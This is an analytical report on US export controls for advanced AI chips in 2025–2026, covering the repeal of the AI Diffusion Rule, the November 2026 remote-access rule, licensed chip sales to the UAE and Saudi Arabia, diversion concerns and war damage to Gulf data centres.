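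GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on 12 May. It agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found that a blanket refusal to enforce a regulation was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", and GAO took this as evidence that the policy went well beyond internal procedure.

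The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the unenforced rule, because it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. A company could argue that it had relied on the press release, but a later administration might not accept that argument.

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it was also unclear whether sellers still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, they had needed one for supplies anywhere outside the United States, but the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced that requirement with a worldwide one. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the earlier requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A spokesperson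 told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023. The think tank FDD (2026) disagreed, arguing that Commerce had partially suspended controls on Chinese firms in May 2025. FDD took the guidance as a sign that American companies had been making illicit sales in the meantime.

### The replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS worked on a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. In the government's spring 2025 list of planned regulations, it proposed to rescind parts of the rule and create a "more streamlined framework", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). On 26 February 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations received a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation".

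According to PYMNTS, Bloomberg described the draft as a major step towards a worldwide strategy for chip exports but cautioned that officials might still change or drop it. The Commerce Department responded that it "will not" return to the Biden framework. On 13 March, after the draft had been under review for 15 days, the department withdrew it without a replacement through a posting on the review office's website, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026). A year after promising a new system, the Trump administration had not issued a general replacement for the Biden framework or formally repealed it.

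### The November 2026 rule

BIS finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed BIS to issue it. Congress was expected to scrutinize the diversion of chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions one case under scrutiny: $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China.

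The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, on which the country allocations depended, and the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two parts of the rule that BIS kept, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

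BIS replaced national totals with two main restrictions. First, sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller meets reporting requirements.

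The second restriction, on remote access, applies worldwide. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to import them. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres networked to work as one count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites.

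A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days to get one. BIS considers applications case by case and exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as the ones online shops use to suggest products. For Chinese customers, the licence requirement is much broader than the remote-access condition of January 2025, which covered only the training of very large models.

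The new rule is closer to what Microsoft and Oracle had asked for, because it targets particular customers and sets no national caps, but it did not settle every complaint. Singapore and Indonesia, both on Smith's list of friends, now face a licence requirement that many other countries don't. Singapore's government responded that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). BIS also repeated the procedure that had angered the trade associations by issuing the rule without prior comment. This time the rule took effect on publication, although BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

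BIS also did not replace everything the caps were meant to do. The two restrictions address diversion and remote access by Chinese companies. They do not limit the size of the cluster a foreign government may have on its soil, although concern about large clusters abroad was the Biden administration's clearest argument for limiting quantity.

### Which Gulf states still need licences

No Gulf state is among the five newly listed countries. Under the 2023 licence requirement, which the November rule restored, sellers still need a licence to ship advanced chips to Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia because these states are on the missile technology list. The exemption for American-headquartered buyers covers only the newly listed countries. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, provided the seller reports the shipment, but needs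 one for a data centre in Saudi Arabia.

The UAE is a partial exception. Under a separate change in 2026, its government and certain approved companies, including G42, no longer need licences and face no cap on what they can buy, according to The Edge Singapore. Other buyers in the UAE apparently still need licences.

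## What chip sales to the Gulf since 2025 show about the dispute

The United States never enforced the national caps, so nobody knows how they would have affected the Gulf. The Trump administration instead negotiated separately with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and the resulting sales offer some evidence about each side's predictions. But governments and companies have announced far more chips than officials have licensed, and nobody has published how many have arrived.

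### From announcement to delivery

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The business newsletter EnterpriseAM reported that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth going to G42, but noted that the exact number was undisclosed. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a preliminary agreement for "hundreds of thousands" of chips.

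Licences came more slowly. The first batch, in October 2025, included nothing for G42, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025). On 19 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The same day, Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, but some were for data centres in the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*.

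Humain received at least some chips in December 2025, according to Just Security. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery to his country in a speech on 8 May 2026, but did not say how many chips it contained (UAE Embassy, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). When the rules changed in July, G42 had received only this first batch.

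It is also unclear how many chips are running. The campus's first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and others. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* said the first 200 megawatts were expected in 2026, and that capacity was still due in September, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE Embassy promises 500 megawatts in 2026 in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt supports about 500,000 chips, so even 200 megawatts would support around 100,000, nearly three times the number G42 was approved to buy in November.

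On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the licence requirement for selected buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and xAI. These buyers can import advanced chips in any quantity. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). The government's exemption does not cover state-owned companies. BIS made no such change for Saudi Arabia.

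### How the totals compare with the cap

Nvidia's specification for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 graphics processors, lists 1,080,000 trillion four-bit operations per second, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros. That is 15,000 trillion per processor. Multiplying 15,000 by the four bits in each operation gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 60,000, almost four times that of an H100.

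The table counts each graphics processor as one chip. Commerce did not define "chip", and Nvidia also sells a GB300 "superchip" containing two processors. If Commerce meant superchips, the approved totals double. Single processors seem more likely, because 500,000 chips per gigawatt is two kilowatts each, roughly what one processor and its share of the rack would use.

| Quantity | Status | GB300s | TPP | Multiple of the UAE's default allocation |
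|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default allocation, 2025–27 | Never enforced | about 13,200 | 0.79 billion | 1 |
| G42, November 2025 | Licensed | up to 35,000 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 |
| Humain, November 2025 | Licensed | up to 35,000 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 |
| G42's share of the UAE deal, per year | Reported | 100,000 | 6 billion | 7.6 |
| Whole UAE deal, per year | Reported | up to 500,000 | 30 billion | 38 |
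| Humain's purchase plan | Announced | 600,000 | 36 billion | 46 |

The last three rows assume that every chip would match a GB300. Saudi Arabia had the same default allocation as the UAE.

A single approval for one Emirati company was thus well over twice what the January 2025 rule would have allowed the whole country by default over three years. But the rule could have accommodated it through its provisions for exceeding that default. With an agreement between the two governments and national validated end user (VEU) status, G42 could have installed 35,000 GB300s once its own limit had risen enough, some time after the end of 2025. The reported 100,000 chips a year would have exceeded even the 2027 limit, and nothing in the rule corresponds to the unlimited access of July 2026.

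### Why the chips were slow to arrive

Opponents of the caps had complained that foreign customers could not count on future supplies, and individual licensing did not solve this problem. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported in April that licensing bottlenecks, departing staff and a lack of policy direction at BIS were threatening Trump's goal of selling more chips abroad.

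Officials also had reasons to hesitate. According to Just Security, the State Department hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, and Commerce reportedly held back approvals while it pressed the UAE to deliver promised investments. Paperwork was probably a smaller obstacle than disagreement over whether to approve the sales. BIS expected the July change to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, while a former Commerce official told Freifeld that the change would leave no more room for debate within the administration.

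For a year, slow decisions limited the Gulf's chip supply much as they had in 2024, and customers had no published figure to plan around. Decisions under a cap might have been slow too, since BIS, the same understaffed agency, would still have had to process licences and vet operators.

### Whether Chinese companies have obtained Gulf chips

There is no well-documented public case of anyone diverting advanced AI chips from a Gulf data centre to China, or of a Chinese company renting a large cluster of them in the Gulf. The Megaspeed affair, covered in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, centres on Singapore. BIS's November 2026 list of diversion risks doesn't include any Gulf states, but this is weak evidence of good behaviour because sellers already needed licences for most Gulf buyers.

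The most serious allegation about G42 is that it gave Huawei technology during the Biden administration, and that this technology later helped extend the range of Chinese air-launched missiles. According to the magazine Domino Theory, the Financial Times reported the transfer and said US intelligence officials believed it had helped the missiles. If true, this is a reason to doubt G42's assurances, but it concerns other technology and does not show that the company has misused Nvidia chips.

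The absence of cases also does not show that individual licensing works. The UAE received its first delivery under the new partnership only in May 2026, and when a customer rents chips, no shipment goes missing for an inspector to find.

The July change also made remote access easier for Chinese customers for several months. Just Security pointed out that Washington had restricted these customers through conditions on export licences, which G42 no longer needed. The November 2026 licence requirement for data centres with large Chinese customers closed part of this gap, since its threshold of 12 million TPP is only 200 GB300s. The requirement appears to cover G42, because Morrison Foerster describes it as an end-use control and BIS said in July that approved Emirati companies remained subject to such controls.

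BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. Inspection results and records of who rented the chips, and for how long, would do much to settle this question, but neither government has published them.

### Whether Huawei could have replaced American suppliers

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading model at the time, has a TPP of roughly 12,500. Kessler's maximum therefore comes to about 2.5 billion TPP, slightly more than G42's November approval and well below the combined approvals for G42 and Humain. Kessler had an interest in showing that export controls worked, but even if his estimate was off by half, Huawei could hardly have supplied a campus needing hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

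Chinese companies still wanted American chips a year later. In July 2026, Domino Theory cited a report that Beijing would let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited quantities of Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the best. Beijing had restricted such imports to protect Huawei and other domestic manufacturers. It wanted the companies to use the H200s only for training and to keep running finished models on Chinese chips. Huawei might therefore compete sooner for Gulf data centres that mostly run finished models than for those that train new ones.

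G42 waited a year for its first American chips under the partnership without any reported move to Huawei. This counts against the warning that restricted customers would quickly turn to China, though not conclusively, because G42 was waiting for a large supply that Washington had promised. A cap might have given it less reason to wait. Al Otaiba told an audience in Washington that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. Just Security points to signs of some hedging, but towards France, where MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, has put more money into a Paris data centre project anchored by the French AI company Mistral.

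The evidence favours the Biden officials' position for 2025, when Huawei had too few chips to take over the Gulf market. It is much less informative about the end of the decade, which worried Microsoft and Oracle more. Huawei's export orders, and the prices and delivery dates it offers Gulf customers, would be the best evidence about that later period.

### What the individual deals secured

The UAE and Saudi Arabia promised investments that the AI Diffusion Rule had not required. The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion in November 2025. The UAE also committed to spend as much in the United States as it spends on AI infrastructure at home, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. It is hard to know how much of this money Gulf funds would have invested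 anyway, since BIS put existing Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

The security terms are harder to compare. In the May 2025 announcement, the UAE promised strict measures against diversion and better checks on customers. The two governments also reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China as well. In November, Commerce made its approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. The Middle East Institute, which supported the sales, urged Commerce to publish the requirements.

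By contrast, BIS had published its detailed standards for VEUs in January 2025, so outsiders could judge those terms, though not the assurances a government would have given in exchange for a higher allocation, which the rule left to negotiation. The November conditions may have been stricter than the VEU standards, but nobody outside the two governments and the companies can check.

Washington gave up much of its leverage over G42 in July. Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in return and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The one major promise is that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners, which would give Washington more direct legal authority over it than VEU status would. BIS set the exemptions for G42 and Core42 to expire on 6 April 2027 unless it decides otherwise. If it renews them without a change of ownership,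 the UAE will keep its access to chips without delivering its main concession.

The July rule also narrowed the group of officials who add companies to the UAE list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. For the 2024 data centre programme, the Departments of Defense and Energy had also reviewed applications.

Such discretion creates a risk of favouritism, and Emirati investment in a Trump family business has made that risk a political issue. Senator Elizabeth Warren told Reuters that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. According to Just Security, the stake cost half a billion dollars and was bought before the November 2025 approvals. Trump has said that he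 did not know about the investment and that his sons handle the business. World Liberty has denied any connection with decisions on chips.

The timing does not prove that the investment influenced a licence. The administration had other motives for helping the UAE, including the UAE's support in the war with Iran, which BIS cited in July. A published limit that applied equally to 100 countries would have given less cause for suspicion, although officials would still have had discretion over exceptions.

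### Where the computing power is, and who controls it

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan eight to ten gigawatts of AI computing, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. The 70,000 chips licensed to G42 and Humain would use only 0.14 to 0.2 gigawatts, depending on the estimate of power per chip. Stargate UAE, Microsoft's $15.2 billion programme in the UAE and a 500-megawatt xAI site in Saudi Arabia were all still under construction in spring 2026, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that Humain's latest plan with Nvidia is for about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts, starting in late 2026, with larger installations from mid-2027.

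The large shift of computing power to the Gulf that Biden officials feared had not happened by late 2026. Slow licensing and the war may explain this better than a lack of ambition.

Control over the chips depends on who operates them and which country they are in. Under the reported terms of the 2025 deal, American companies would have received four-fifths of the UAE's chips, leaving them in charge of most of the computing power. But BIS did not include that ratio in the July rule, so G42 may now buy more than a fifth. Just Security argues that G42 could acquire millions of chips and host the most advanced models, though it has less staff and capacity than the American cloud companies. Even data centres run by American companies would remain under Emirati jurisdiction, which was the core of the Biden administration's argument for limiting the number of chips. An inventory of operating chips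 by site, owner and tenant would show how far control has shifted.

### Damage from the Iran war

The debate over caps in January 2025 was mostly about who might misuse Gulf data centres. Since the war with Iran began in February 2026, the data centres' owners have also had to worry about losing them. Amazon said that "objects" struck one of its data centres in the UAE on 1 March and caused a fire, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). Reuters reported damage to two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video with a map of the site, which is near an air base hosting American troops.

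The war has also weakened the commercial case for building there. Before it, developers in the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than in the United States, according to a model by two of the Just Security analysts. They estimate that returns in the UAE would probably fall below American ones if the war added a six-month delay, raised construction costs excluding computing equipment by 10%, and required annual war insurance costing 0.5% of capital spending. The Middle East Institute, by contrast, argues that Iran tried to frighten investors away and failed.

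Emirati officials are now revising plans for the Abu Dhabi campus, six people told Reuters. The first phase is likely to go ahead with added protection, while the rest may become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 responded that work was progressing as planned. Spreading the computing power across sites would make it harder to destroy in one attack. This would also make training a leading model in the UAE harder, unless fast links allowed the sites to work as one cluster.
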